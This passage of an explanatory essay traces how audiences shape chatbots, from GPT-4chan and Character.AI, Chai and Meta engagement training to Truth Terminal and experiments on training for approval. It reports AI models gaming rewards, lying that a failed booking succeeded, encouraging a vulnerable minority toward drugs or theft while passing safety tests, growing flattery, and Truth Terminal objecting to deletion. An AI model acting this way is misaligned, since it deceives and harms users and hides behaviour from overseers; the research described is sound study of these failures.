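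Kilcher's main video showed only mild examples of the output, but people who tried the model themselves saw worse. One asked it how to get a girlfriend and was told "by taking away the rights of women". On the model's page at Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, KCramer, in *Decision to Post*, reported feeding it four harmless tweets. One reply was a single racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. She considered three of the four replies "off the rails" and guessed from this that perhaps 20,000 of the bots' posts had been toxic. Four trials are too few to support that figure, since they are compatible with any rate from about 20% to 99%, and she tested the model on tweets, whereas the bots posted in 4chan threads. But in his own documentation, Kilcher warned that the model was very likely to produce hate speech, and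 strongly advised against deploying it without strict limits on its scope, impact and duration.

KCramer could understand training and testing such a model, but she objected to letting it post unfiltered and told Kilcher that he was responsible for what it wrote. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, agreed that building and testing the model was acceptable, but she thought no ethics board would have approved an experiment that exposed people, many of them probably teenagers, to harmful posts without their knowledge or consent. She also wanted Hugging Face to make researchers apply for access, as custodians of medical data do.

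Kilcher asked Oakden-Rayner for a concrete example of harm that nobody could have caused with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words. He told The Verge that the project was a "prank" and that people on /pol/ expected bots and very bad language. He also noted that he hadn't released the code that did the posting. He was probably right that 30,000 more abusive posts changed little on that board. But this doesn't answer the objection about consent, and the case for restricting the model concerned other sites. The Gradient argued that anyone who wanted to flood a different site with abuse could now download a model that already wrote it, along with code for running it on a server. After the exchange, Oakden-Rayner received transphobic and other hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned.

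On 21 June the AI researcher Percy Liang and the political scientist Rob Reich circulated a statement condemning the deployment. It had 360 signatures by 5 July, many from people at universities and large technology companies. Liang accepted that there could be good scientific reasons to train a model on toxic text, but thought this deployment had none. Vee notes that university boards for human-subjects research had no say over Kilcher, because he had worked outside any institution.

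Hugging Face did have some control, since it hosted the model. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", but at first the company left the model available for download. He gave two conditions for this: the documentation and video carried clear warnings, and the company had disabled the box that let visitors try the model on its page. He also thought that researchers could learn from it, partly because it had beaten GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. (The Gradient replied that on the multiple-choice version all these models did worse than random guessing, so a slightly higher score meant little.)

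Other users objected that letting people download the model was more dangerous than the box, because anyone who downloaded it could produce posts in bulk. Hugging Face rushed out a feature to restrict access, which had not been ready when Kilcher consulted the company before the release. Soon after adding the feature, the company disabled access entirely. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and one of them had put a copy on the Internet Archive.

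## Platforms where users write, rate and rank characters, 2021 to 2026

Kilcher trained GPT-4chan himself, ran the bots that posted its output and decided when to stop them. On a character platform, by contrast, a company supplies the language model, an amateur writes a character description, and strangers chat with the result, usually in private. Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI, the best-known of these services, in 2021. Chai runs a rival app, and Meta lets people create characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

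On Character.AI, a creator has to supply only a name and a greeting, the message that opens each conversation. The creator can also add a tagline, a description and a "definition", which can hold up to 32,000 letters of biography and sample dialogue. Lee and Joseph (2025), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, collected about three million characters and found long descriptions for 33% of them and definitions for only 4%, though they could count only the definitions visible to their software. The model therefore has to make up most characters' personalities from a name and a few lines of text. This is easier if the character is already famous, and at least a quarter of the English-language characters came from a known film, game, cartoon or other fandom.

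The site checks what creators type against a list of banned words, but not reliably. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* reports that a character described as a "pedophile" got through and was still on the site several months after the researchers told the company.

### What each action can change

People who chat with a character can reply, ask for a different answer, edit or delete what it wrote, and rate it. Whether this affects other people depends on what the company does with the data. Chai and Meta have published detailed accounts. Meta's is *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes Character.AI's methods as opaque, so the last column of the table covers only Chai and Meta.

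| Action | This conversation | This character, for everyone | The shared model or its scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending another message | The model reads it before later replies | No effect unless the author reacts | Chai and Meta have both used it as a sign of a good reply |
| Asking for a different answer | Replaces the answer | No effect unless the author reacts | Chai has used it as a sign of a bad reply |
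| Editing or deleting an answer | Changes what the model reads next | No effect unless the author reacts | Neither company describes using it |
| Rating an answer | No effect described | No effect described | Chai has tested it, and Meta uses thumbs-ups |
| Rewriting the character's description | May change later replies | Changes it | No direct effect |

Neither company describes a way for users' chats to change just one character for everybody. The character's author can do this by rewriting its text, and can also remove the character. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* describes a Reddit user who was sobbing because a creator had deleted an account, which erased the user's favourite bot and every story they had made with it.

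### How Chai turned behaviour into a score

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) explains how Chai used its audience to choose replies. The company started with a version of GPT-J, the free model that Kilcher also used. This version was fine-tuned on novels because training on ordinary conversations had produced bland replies.

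Chai then needed examples of good and bad replies. It collected 50 million replies from its app and labelled them by what the user did next, instead of paying people to judge them. A reply was good under one rule if the user sent another message, or two more messages in later tests, and under another if the user did not ask for a replacement. A third rule used star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies.

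Chai then used these labels to train a reward model, a small GPT-2 that used the latest part of a conversation to estimate the chance that the newest reply would count as good. For each user message, GPT-J generated four replies, and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest. Frank chose among ten drafts in a similar way, but its predictor learned from people reading along, while Chai's learned from the people in the conversations. Because the labels came from across the app, users losing interest in one character also affected which replies were chosen for the others.

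Finally, Chai tested the system on live users, whom it assigned at random to versions with and without a reward model. In a 30-day test, it compared reward models that predicted different things:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for another answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
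| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These percentages are relative. If 10 of every 100 new users were still chatting on day 30 without a reward model, the best reward model would raise that number to about 13. The paper does not give the actual rates. Conversation length increased most with the reward model that predicted whether people would continue, but that model did the least to bring people back a month later. Operators who want long conversations would therefore choose a different reward model from operators who want returning users, and might end up with a different bot.

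Star ratings were less useful. Users gave the maximum of four stars to 84.3% of the replies they rated, and a reward model trained to predict four-star ratings made no clear difference to conversation length. A reward model trained to avoid replies rated one or two stars increased conversation length by about 10%.

More data strengthened the audience's influence. Each tenfold increase in the number of labelled replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, and the gain was still growing at 24 million replies. Choosing among 16 drafts instead of four made conversations nearly 14% longer, but Chai stayed with four. Using 16 would have quadrupled the cost of writing replies, and conversations became 3% shorter when Chai deliberately added a one-second delay.

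The paper's abstract reports a gain in conversation length of up to 70%, but the highest figure in the text is 54%. Part of that came from switching to Pygmalion, a different fine-tuned version of GPT-J; the reward model alone added about 37%. The paper also seems to have been published unfinished, since it gives one improvement as "X%". Still, the groups were large and random, so there is little reason to doubt that selection kept people chatting. Its effect on the characters is much less clear, because Irvine and colleagues did not compare the content of chosen and rejected replies. The chosen replies may have been funnier, more flattering, more sexual or just more likely to end in a question.

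### Contests between models

Chai went on to vary the model as well as the reply. For *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), Lu, Liu and colleagues combined three small models, including Pygmalion, by picking one at random to write each reply. Each model received the whole conversation so far, including the other models' replies. The blend kept people engaged for longer than any of the three models alone or OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. The comparison with GPT-3.5 is less informative, because the small models used Chai's fine-tuning and reward model and the paper mentions neither for GPT-3.5. The study does show that people will happily talk to a character whose consecutive replies come from different models.

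In April 2023 Chai launched Chaiverse, a platform where outside developers could submit small models they had fine-tuned on any text they liked. The app's users then chatted with these models and gave feedback. Chai offered $1 million in prizes to the developers at the top of a leaderboard, and advertised live feedback from more than 1.4 million daily users. Unlike a character's author, a contestant controlled the model but not the characters it would play.

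By January 2024 the platform had received 1,211 models, according to a white paper by Chai (2024). Chai judged them mainly by how long people spent in the app. The company reported that its own models had 20% higher engagement than GPT-3.5 on day 30, and that a combination of the best contest entries had 40% higher engagement than Chai's own models. Together these figures produce the 68% gain that Chai advertised (1.2 × 1.4 = 1.68). The white paper gives no group sizes or margins of error, so its results deserve less confidence than those from 2023.

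Chai also planned a "controller" that would match models to conversations. It would describe each model and each conversation with a few numbers, multiply the corresponding numbers and add the results to get a score. In the white paper's example, the numbers stand for role-play, creativity and information. A model with 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3 scores 0.04 + 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.49 for a conversation with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7. The model with the highest score would write the reply, so two people talking to the same character, with the same description, could get replies from different models.

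In an undated blog post, Chai announced the controller as "a new type of reward model". It also said that everyone had automatically received a new model and new guardrails, so every character on the app may have changed without its author editing it. On the code-sharing site GitHub, Chai lists software for "internal reward models and PPO training". PPO changes a model's weights so that its replies earn higher scores, and Irvine and colleagues had described selection as a first step towards it. The listing suggests that Chai went on to use PPO in development, but not that it released the resulting model.

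### Why Meta did not train directly on users' reactions

Meta retrained the model behind its users' characters, partly on users' conversations. It produced 15 versions from January 2024 onwards, eight of them after the public launch that July. For each round, it sampled recent conversations and asked trained annotators to choose between alternative replies. Meta trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train the chat model. Seven of the eight post-launch versions increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on a measure of how much people used the characters.

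No character could supply more than 3% of the sampled conversations, which limited how much even a very popular bully character could influence the shared model.

Meta relied less on users' reactions than on annotators' choices. It trained separate models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, send a thumbs-up or react in several other ways, but Nie and colleagues decided that these predictions were unsuitable as direct training targets. People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the bot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so a predictor could learn to reward flattery. They also tended to skip the thumbs-up when the bot asked a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, which taught the predictor to prefer long answers over useful questions. Meta used only the predictions of continuing and of thumbs-ups, as extra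 scores for choosing fine-tuning examples.

Version 12 went wrong even with annotators in charge. On users' conversations, the reward model scored it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, an unusually high figure. On Meta's internal conversations, the new version won only 43.7% of the time. When real users tried it, the main measure of use fell by 2.9%, and the bot used far more emojis than before. Meta concluded that the model had learned to exploit its reward model, and afterwards tried to keep such win rates below 65%.

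### What users believe about training

Character.AI's users talk about training too, but they usually mean writing definitions, supplying example dialogue or editing a bot's replies so that it plays a character accurately. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* covers 22,374 Reddit posts from October 2022 to March 2025, of which 1,441 (6.4%) discuss this kind of training. The paper gives this as 17.23% of the posts about communication, but its percentages for motives, identity and emotions all imply the same total of about 8,360 posts, so the figure is probably a share of the posts on any of these subjects. A language model sorted the posts, after the researchers had checked its judgement against their own on 400 posts.

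Much of the users' advice is sound. One user fills as much of the 500-letter description as possible, and another gets the best results from sample dialogue. Both methods give the model more text to imitate, without changing its weights. The warning that people who write only single sentences will get single sentences back is sound for the same reason. Editing a reply also gives the model text to imitate, but its effect, like that of message length, ends with the conversation.

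A model's tendencies can override even a clear instruction. One user specified a height of 5'3" for a male character and 5'5" for themselves, but the bot kept saying that the character towered over them. The researchers attribute this to the conventions of romantic fiction, which the model presumably learned in its original training.

One user suggested rating replies on Character.AI to see whether it helped, and outsiders know little more than that about what ratings do there. If the site works like Chai or Meta, a rating affects something all the characters share and does little for the character that received it.

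Another user thought bots had become domineering because other people had typed their wildest fantasies into them. An experiment at Meta suggests that something like this can happen. Researchers there hid all emojis from the reward model so that it could not reward them, but the chat model's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues concluded that the model was copying the style of the earlier conversation and that training had amplified the habit.

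But a simpler explanation on Character.AI is that creators write domineering characters. Two people who judged samples of greetings for Lee and Joseph rated the user as less powerful than the other characters 42.8% of the time and as more powerful 16.8% of the time. A model that followed such greetings would be domineering even if it had never been trained on users' chats.

*Technically Love* (2026) finds that people on Reddit also often blame the company for shorter or shallower replies, which they attribute to a model update or stricter filters. They may well be right, since Chai's announcement shows that a company can change every character at once. But they can rarely check without the old model.

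### Popular characters and their imitators

An audience can also change a platform by choosing whom to talk to. In Lee and Joseph's collection, 1.6% of the characters received more than 80% of the interactions, while the typical character had 373 interactions and one like. The collection started from creators featured on the home page, so it may contain too many popular characters, but attention was clearly very concentrated.

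Four of the ten most-used characters opened with a threat or an insult, and together they accounted for about half of the group's 2.6 billion chats. One of them, Alice the Bully, greeted people with "Get out of my way, you dweeb" and had 259 million chats. Users evidently don't always prefer flattery, at least in a greeting. Later messages may differ, since a bully who slowly warms to the user could be more flattering than a friend who was nice from the start.

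*Caught in a Mafia Romance* reports that characters on a list curated by Character.AI had a median of about 20,000 interactions, compared with 469 for the other characters in the study. The listing may have made these characters popular, or the company may have listed them because they already were, and a single count cannot separate the two.

Preferences like these can change the mix of characters even if no bot learns anything. Suppose 20% of characters are rude, and each rude one attracts three times as many chats as a polite one. Rude characters then get 43% of the chats. If creators copy what is popular, 43% of the next generation will be rude, and those characters will get 69% of the chats. After another round, the share will be 87%. The change would be slower on a real platform, where old characters stay available and many creators write what they like.

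Nobody seems to have measured how much creators copy one another. Lee and Joseph found the same situations over and over, such as arranged marriages to mafia bosses and crushes at school, but creators could have taken these from romance novels and fan fiction. To measure copying, researchers would need to know when each character appeared and whether similar characters became more common after a hit. There is better evidence that some creators listen to their audience, because they published characters that were really notices, with greetings that invited people to request new bots.

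A few creators have a very large influence. The ten most-followed had each made between 100 and 700 characters, and each creator's characters had between 216 million and almost a billion chats. When one of them rewrites a popular character's greeting, millions of later conversations may start differently.

### Is it the character or the model?

A character may behave badly because its author wrote it that way or because the company's model is at fault. Character.AI has faced lawsuits over harm to young users and barred under-18s from open-ended chat in November 2025. Safety tests from 2026 suggest that the model, or whatever instructions and filters the company adds to it, matters a great deal.

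*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested two neutral characters on Character.AI, a boyfriend and a girlfriend, using simulated users in 25 scenarios. It deliberately avoided characters with names like "Toxic Girlfriend", which could have inflated the harm it found. It classed 46.9% of the characters' replies as emotionally neutral and 15.1% as caring.

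But a warm tone does not make a reply safe. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested how chatbots treat people in crisis, counting the warning signs in each conversation and classing five or more as high-intensity harm. On Character.AI, a bully character reached that level in 86.7% of trials and a friend character in 85.0%, though the two should be near opposites. A therapist character did worst, at 92.5%, which is worrying because a character called Psychologist was among the ten most popular in Lee and Joseph's collection. The problem is not confined to companion apps. Among general assistants, Grok 4.3 reached that level in 82.5% of trials and Claude Sonnet 5 in 10.0%.

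These comparisons change the company, the model and the character all at once. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the characters fixed by having ten general-purpose models play the same set of companions, while a simulated user tried to provoke a particular kind of harm, such as manipulation or encouragement of self-harm. After seven turns, 5.4% of GPT-5.6 Luna's conversations had become unsafe, compared with 57.9% of Qwen3-32B's. The character descriptions cannot explain this tenfold difference, because they were the same for both models. The percentages do not show how often harm happens in practice, because the test did not include the platforms' own models and ordinary users are not usually trying to make a bot fail.

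Across the ten models, 9.8% of one-turn conversations and 28.1% of seven-turn ones were unsafe. This increase is a good reason to test long conversations, but it does not establish that the characters got worse as the conversation went on, because a longer conversation also gives a model more chances to fail. If every reply carried the same independent 9.8% risk, about 51% of seven-turn conversations would contain a failure. The real figure is lower, probably in part because some situations are much riskier than others.

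People who run characters outside these platforms can choose the model. SillyTavern, an open-source program, lets them combine a character description with a rented model or one they host. Some may prefer a model fine-tuned for role-play, but that fine-tuning can make the character less safe. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) examines this risk, using heroes as well as villains such as Freddy Krueger. Switching to such a model could make a gentle character more dangerous even if its description stays the same.

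## Truth Terminal and money as feedback, 2024 to 2025

Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, made the bot Truth Terminal by downloading a free model and training it himself. It began posting on X (formerly Twitter) in June 2024. By late October, a venture capitalist had given it $50,000 in bitcoin, and traders had sent it tokens worth over a million dollars.

That month, Ayrey wrote in a post quoted in IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey* that "audience reinforcement" was putting "evolutionary pressure" on the bot's character. The money is fairly easy to trace, but its effect on the bot's writing is much less clear, because Ayrey chose what the public saw.

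### How Ayrey built the bot

In March 2024 Ayrey launched Infinite Backrooms, a website that published endless conversations between two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus model. He used long, strange prompts, rather than retraining, to draw Claude out of its usual assistant manner. In one conversation, the two copies invented a mock religion about "goatse", an obscene shock image from the early web. Ayrey and Claude then wrote a spoof research paper about the religion, which Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* dates to 20 April.

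Ayrey next tried to make a copy of himself that could keep talking to Claude for him. He told Pirate Wires, an online magazine, that because of a mistake in his code, the training text was mostly exchanges in which Claude had refused to go along with something he said. He had wanted a model with his curiosity and self-reflection, but the model he got wrote like the teenage internet troll he had once been.

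The model was a version of Llama 70B, which Meta lets people download. Ayrey told Agnew in an interview, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that the training text was "maybe 500 megabytes". *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of events on the forum LessWrong, describes about 500 conversations plus the spoof paper. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because each conversation would have to average about a megabyte, or roughly 170,000 words. Either one figure is wrong or the training text contained a good deal more material.

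### How Ayrey made a post

The model wrote into a simulated computer terminal. When it typed a command beginning "twitter post", the words in quotation marks became the text of a tweet. The terminal also displayed a reminder, in capitals, that the model sometimes got stuck on one thread of thought and should return to Twitter.

Ayrey told Agnew that he would "select branches", find the salient parts, generate more text from them and work towards something new. In a system like this, the model writes several continuations, the operator picks one, and the model continues from it. With three continuations at each of four steps, there are 81 possible texts, of which the public sees at most one.

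This gives an operator more influence than choosing among finished drafts does, because each choice becomes part of the context for the next step. Suppose a subject turns up in 5% of continuations. Someone who looks at three of them at each of four steps has a 46% chance of seeing it at least once, and after they pick it, the model will probably stay on the subject. They can steer the bot a long way without typing a word. (Ayrey has not said how many branches he usually looked at.)

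The philosopher Lazar (2024) reports in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* that Ayrey also filtered out racism but allowed sexual content, and chose which posts the bot would answer. Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal* (2024) quotes him saying in July 2024 that "there's no unsupervised posting yet".

### From a shock meme to a token

The bot's first post, on 17 June, said it was "online and ready to dispense truths", and four months later the post had about 40 likes. According to the timeline in *Truth Terminal*, the bot did not mention the shock meme for its first few weeks. On 5 July it said it was switching its main source of information from X to a board on 4chan, and later that day it mentioned goats. On 8 July a user asked it a question containing the phrase "deep shitposts", and about three hours later it replied with its first reference to goatse. Know Your Meme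 dates the first reference to 7 July, perhaps because of time zones. From then on, the bot described its purpose as promoting the "Goatse Singularity".

The LessWrong reconstruction compares this to a sleeper agent, a model with a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. A simpler explanation is that the religion was in the training text, so the subject was likely to come up by chance eventually. Once it had, it could easily recur, because Ayrey let the model reread its earlier posts.

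According to The Information, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen found the bot when it had a few dozen followers. On 8 July he shared a post in which Ayrey had shown what the bot would do with $5 million, and added "FREE @truth_terminal". In the negotiation that followed, the bot asked for money for a new processor, "AI tunings" and "financial security", and its plans included a film and a cryptocurrency. It also posted that it would make money only in ways that fitted its core goals of making fart jokes, writing poetry and thinking about the goatse singularity. Andreessen gave it $50,000. An operator can spend money on more training, so money can affect a bot in a way that likes can't.

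For the next three months the bot kept posting about its religion and mentioned a planned token only once. Lazar, who had followed it from the start, was getting a bit bored. On the evening of 10 October, it posted about an imaginary species called Goatseus Maximus. Just over an hour later, somebody on X showed the bot a new cryptocurrency called Goatseus Maximus (GOAT). According to *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), an anonymous developer had created the coin. Ayrey publicly asked the bot whether it endorsed the coin, and 12 minutes later it said it did.

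GOAT was a memecoin, a token whose value depends mostly on the popularity of a joke. People sent about 1.93 million GOAT to a wallet that Ayrey managed for the bot. Those tokens were worth a million dollars when the price reached 52 cents, around 20 October. According to Pirate Wires, the total value of all GOAT later peaked at $1.3 billion.

### What changed after people started watching

| Trait | Before the bot had many followers | Afterwards |
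|---|---|---|
| The goatse religion | In the training text, and in posts from early July | Still a main subject in October |
| Crude, attention-seeking humour | In the training text, because of Ayrey's mistake | Continued |
| Objecting to deletion | In private chats with Ayrey, before it had an X account | Became part of its public story |
| Interest in money and tokens | In its July plans for a grant | Grew from one post about a token in three months to repeated endorsements |
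| Generosity towards Ayrey | No early example | In private chats by March 2025, including offers to give him all its tokens |

The audience is very unlikely to have created the religion, because the bot also kept bringing it up with the Claude models in Infinite Backrooms, where no audience was rewarding it. Know Your Meme describes one of those models reprimanding the bot for this. The audience's attention may still have helped keep the religion prominent on X.

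The clearest change is in what the bot promoted. It could only endorse GOAT once somebody had created it, but it also began to mention other people's coins. Nobody has published a count of these posts. One covering the months before and after 10 October would show how much of the bot's output the traders took over.

### How the audience could reach the model

Ayrey could have retrained the model on its own posts and the replies to them, but no public account shows that he did. One hint that he changed the model is that the LessWrong reconstruction identifies it as Llama 3.1, which Meta released on 23 July 2024 (Willison, *Introducing Llama 3.1*), five weeks after the bot began posting. Either the reconstruction has the wrong version, or Ayrey trained a new model after the bot had become popular. Even if he did, retraining would not explain the religion or the humour, since both were there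 before.

Replies did reach the model through its context, which Lazar describes as receiving a limited stream of other people's posts, including some replies and private messages. Pirate Wires reports that the bot once posted about a token because an account had threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. On 21 October the bot briefly endorsed a coin called Russell, whose price rose 30% within hours. A promoter could therefore profit from one reply that got the bot to endorse a coin, even if the bot's character did not change.

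The third route is Ayrey's own choices, some of which he has described. He told Agnew that the model, by being funny and memorable, had "persuaded me" to act on its behalf. Nostalgebraist's aims for Frank similarly changed as that bot became popular, but Ayrey was talking about Truth Terminal's effect on him, and some of that came before it had an audience. For example, he gave it an X account after it had told him in private that it did not want him to delete it.

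At least once, he resisted the crowd because of the attention it gave the bot. Traders were writing to it constantly, and he eventually built a filter that reduced its dealings with them. He also told Pirate Wires in 2025 that he did not let it tweet some things. These decisions affected what the public saw, but we can't tell from them whether he had come to prefer the kinds of post that the public rewarded.

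### Did Ayrey steer the posts?

According to IQ.wiki, Ayrey said in October 2024 that the bot wrote its tweets autonomously, without his intervention. X users attached a more careful note to a post that month, writing that the bot wrote its own content and that its human creator curated and posted it (Birdwatch Archive, 2024). Both statements can be true if "autonomously" means only that Ayrey did not write the words.

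The version of the story that spread on social media left Ayrey out. The Daily Dot quotes a popular thread in which two AIs create a meme and another AI discovers it, becomes obsessed and is soon nearly a millionaire. The Information wrote that the bot promoted GOAT without prompting from Ayrey, and Blockworks called this an "apparently independent choice". But according to the LessWrong timeline, Ayrey asked the question that the bot was answering. If he worked as he described to Agnew, he may also have selected the answer. The model might well have endorsed the coin anyway, since it was named after the model's own joke.

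On 21 October, after GOAT's price had been falling, the account posted "The ticker is $GOAT". According to an unsigned draft of Wikipedia's *Truth Terminal* entry, this increased suspicion that Ayrey was intervening to support the price. The timing is weak evidence of that, because the price rose and fell sharply that month, and a bot that often mentioned GOAT was bound to do so after some of the falls.

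Others pointed to spelling mistakes as proof that a person was writing the posts, and the price fell sharply. The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* (2024) reports Ayrey's reply that language models make typos because they predict what comes next in a text. Typos do prove little, especially from a model trained on informal chat. But the fall in price suggests that some buyers were paying for the idea of an AI author, which gave Ayrey a financial reason to play down his own part. However, he had said in July, before there was any token, that he supervised the posts, and after GOAT had taken off he described selecting branches to Agnew.

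Blockworks also guessed that Ayrey had nudged the bot towards Andreessen, since hundreds of other people were competing for its attention. The guess seems unnecessary, because that competition was in October, whereas Andreessen approached the bot in July, when it had few followers.

Ayrey could settle much of the argument by publishing the drafts he rejected, with dates. If GOAT appeared in, say, 10% of the drafts and 40% of the posts, he was selecting for it, whether or not he meant to support the price. If the two figures were close, most of the promotion came from the model.

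### Why a token differs from a like

A bot's operator gets information about a particular post from its likes, and perhaps some satisfaction, but anyone who holds a token linked to the bot has a financial stake in the attention the bot receives. Ayrey disclosed that he held 1.25 million GOAT, all of it gifts. The bot held another 1.93 million, so every one-cent rise in the price added about $32,000 to the two wallets, including $12,500 to his own.

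He promised not to trade on his inside knowledge and to leave the bot's holdings alone until there was a transparent way to govern them. If he kept these promises, he could not profit quickly from a well-timed post, but he would still be richer if the price stayed high.

The price also reflects opinions very unevenly. Suppose 10,000 people see a post, 9,900 find it disgusting and 100 buy the token. The price will probably rise, because people who own no tokens have none to sell. Frank's predictor also treated disgust as attention, but it counted each reader's like or reblog equally. In a token market, one person who spends $100,000 outweighs a thousand who spend $50 each. On 24 October, the exchange Binance began offering GOAT futures with up to 75 times leverage (a $1 deposit could back a $75 bet). This gave people who disliked GOAT a way to bet against it, though few offended readers are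 likely to have used it.

A token's price is therefore a poor guide to which posts people like. It also moves with the market. On 25 October, The Block reported that over the previous day GOAT had fallen nearly 17%, Koala AI 16%, and Fartcoin, another token that Truth Terminal had inspired, over 30%. An operator who treated each fall as a negative reaction to the latest post would be learning mostly from noise.

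The money influenced the bot through people. It gave Ayrey a stake in the bot's fame and strangers a reason to write to it. None of the published accounts describes software that fed the price back to the model or used it to score drafts. Blockworks compared the bot's wallet to a billboard, since anyone with a coin to promote could send some there and hope that traders would notice. The wallet soon contained over 300 kinds of token, most nearly worthless. Token holders can gain more than fans who retweet a joke and at best get more like it, because they can sell at a profit if the bot brings in new buyers.

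### After the boom

In January 2025 Ayrey sold Fartcoin from the bot's wallet in a private deal. CryptoRank put the amount at 15 million tokens. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* that Ayrey required the buyer to hold the tokens "responsibly". Selling privately avoided a large sale on the open market, which could have pushed the price down.

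That month Ayrey also set up a foundation through which the bot could enter into contracts. He regarded this as a step towards legal personhood, but human custodians still had to act for the bot, much as he had managed its wallet.

By March 2025 the account had about 250,000 followers, and Ayrey was trying to change the bot's character through a smaller audience. His research lab, Upward Spiral, had invited people interested in AI consciousness, child development and dreams to talk to it in a forum. The lab also planned to train models, including Truth Terminal, on text that expressed values such as consent and collaboration. The bot's generous offers to Ayrey date from this period, but he has not shown whether they came from new training or from talking with kinder people.

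Other operators could copy the character without asking Andy Ayrey. Hugging Face's *ct agents*, a public set of training examples, pairs requests for a tweet in Truth Terminal's style with posts for a model to imitate. In one post, the writer claims to be a simulation trained to write like Ayrey. A bot trained on these examples might make the same claim, even if its operator had never met him.

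## Experiments on training for audience approval, 2024 to 2026

Truth Terminal's posts changed as its audience grew, but Ayrey was choosing the posts the whole time and may also have changed the model. Nobody can run that autumn again without the traders. Tay and Frank pose the same difficulty, because each bot existed only once and several possible causes were at work together. An experimenter can instead make copies of one model, train some of them on people's reactions and give every copy the same prompts. Consistent differences between the replies then come from the training. (Chai's live-user tests had comparison groups too, but did not examine what the bot wrote.)

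Most of these experiments use simulated people, usually language models instructed to play readers or customers. This is cheap and hurts nobody, but the results depend on how realistic the simulated preferences are.

### Engagement and thumbs, 2024

A bot can optimize for engagement without being retrained. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan and colleagues (2024) had a language model revise tweets for engagement, with its earlier tweets in the context window. The tweets became more engaging but also more toxic, an example of reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose. An operator could stop it in this case by emptying the context window.

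Later work on agreement, though not on toxic tweets, supports the general point that context alone can change how a model behaves. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages designed to tempt a model into agreeing, and tested 14 models. They counted "inappropriate agreement", where a reply endorsed something it should have corrected or questioned. Putting a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate by 6.97 percentage points. A chat history from a different person also raised it, but long analytical text lowered it slightly, so the extra length did not cause the increase.

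Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used simulated user feedback to change a model's weights. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta chat model that already had safety training, and used language models to play users who gave its replies a thumbs up or down. They then trained it with a method called KTO, which made approved kinds of reply more likely and disapproved kinds less likely. The new version talked to more simulated users, and the researchers repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

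In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give a thumbs down when the model mentioned it. After training, the model claimed that the booking had gone through or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In therapy-style chats, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because those users approved of encouragement. It also learned to agree with extreme political views. These behaviors appeared after only a few rounds of training.

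Not all real users reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a small minority who did. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while treating everyone else properly. It could recognise them from background text that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted when the text left this out. An operator who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none from these users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the change.

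The obvious remedies worked badly. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, which improved the model's test scores more than its behaviour. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. With this filter, the model stopped lying in the booking task but started discouraging people from travelling, for example by mentioning the weather in New York, which the filter caught less easily.

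These results show what training can do when some users reliably reward harm, but not how many real users do so. In one setting, which Williams and colleagues themselves call unrealistic, users who followed bad advice always enjoyed the outcome and rated the chatbot accordingly. They found similar problems in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights. They found no significant extra harm from training over longer conversations of up to ten steps, because the training became unstable.

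### How strongly training follows a reward

A model that did nothing except maximise its reward would end up repeating whichever answer scored highest. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for straying from the original model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the result of balancing the two:

p(y) ∝ p0(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

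Here y is a possible answer, p0(y) is its probability in the original model, r(y) is its reward and p(y) is its probability after ideal training. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so p(y) equals the right-hand side for y divided by the sum of the right-hand sides for all possible answers.

Suppose someone asks a bot whether her poem is good, and the bot has only two answers. It gives an honest one 80% of the time and a flattering one 20% of the time. The reward model scores the honest answer 0 and the flattering answer 1. With β = 1, the honest answer gets 0.8 × exp(0) = 0.8, and the flattering one gets 0.2 × exp(1) = 0.54. The total is 1.34, so the bot now flatters her 40% of the time. A weaker penalty has a much larger effect:

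| β | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Share of flattery after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 29% |
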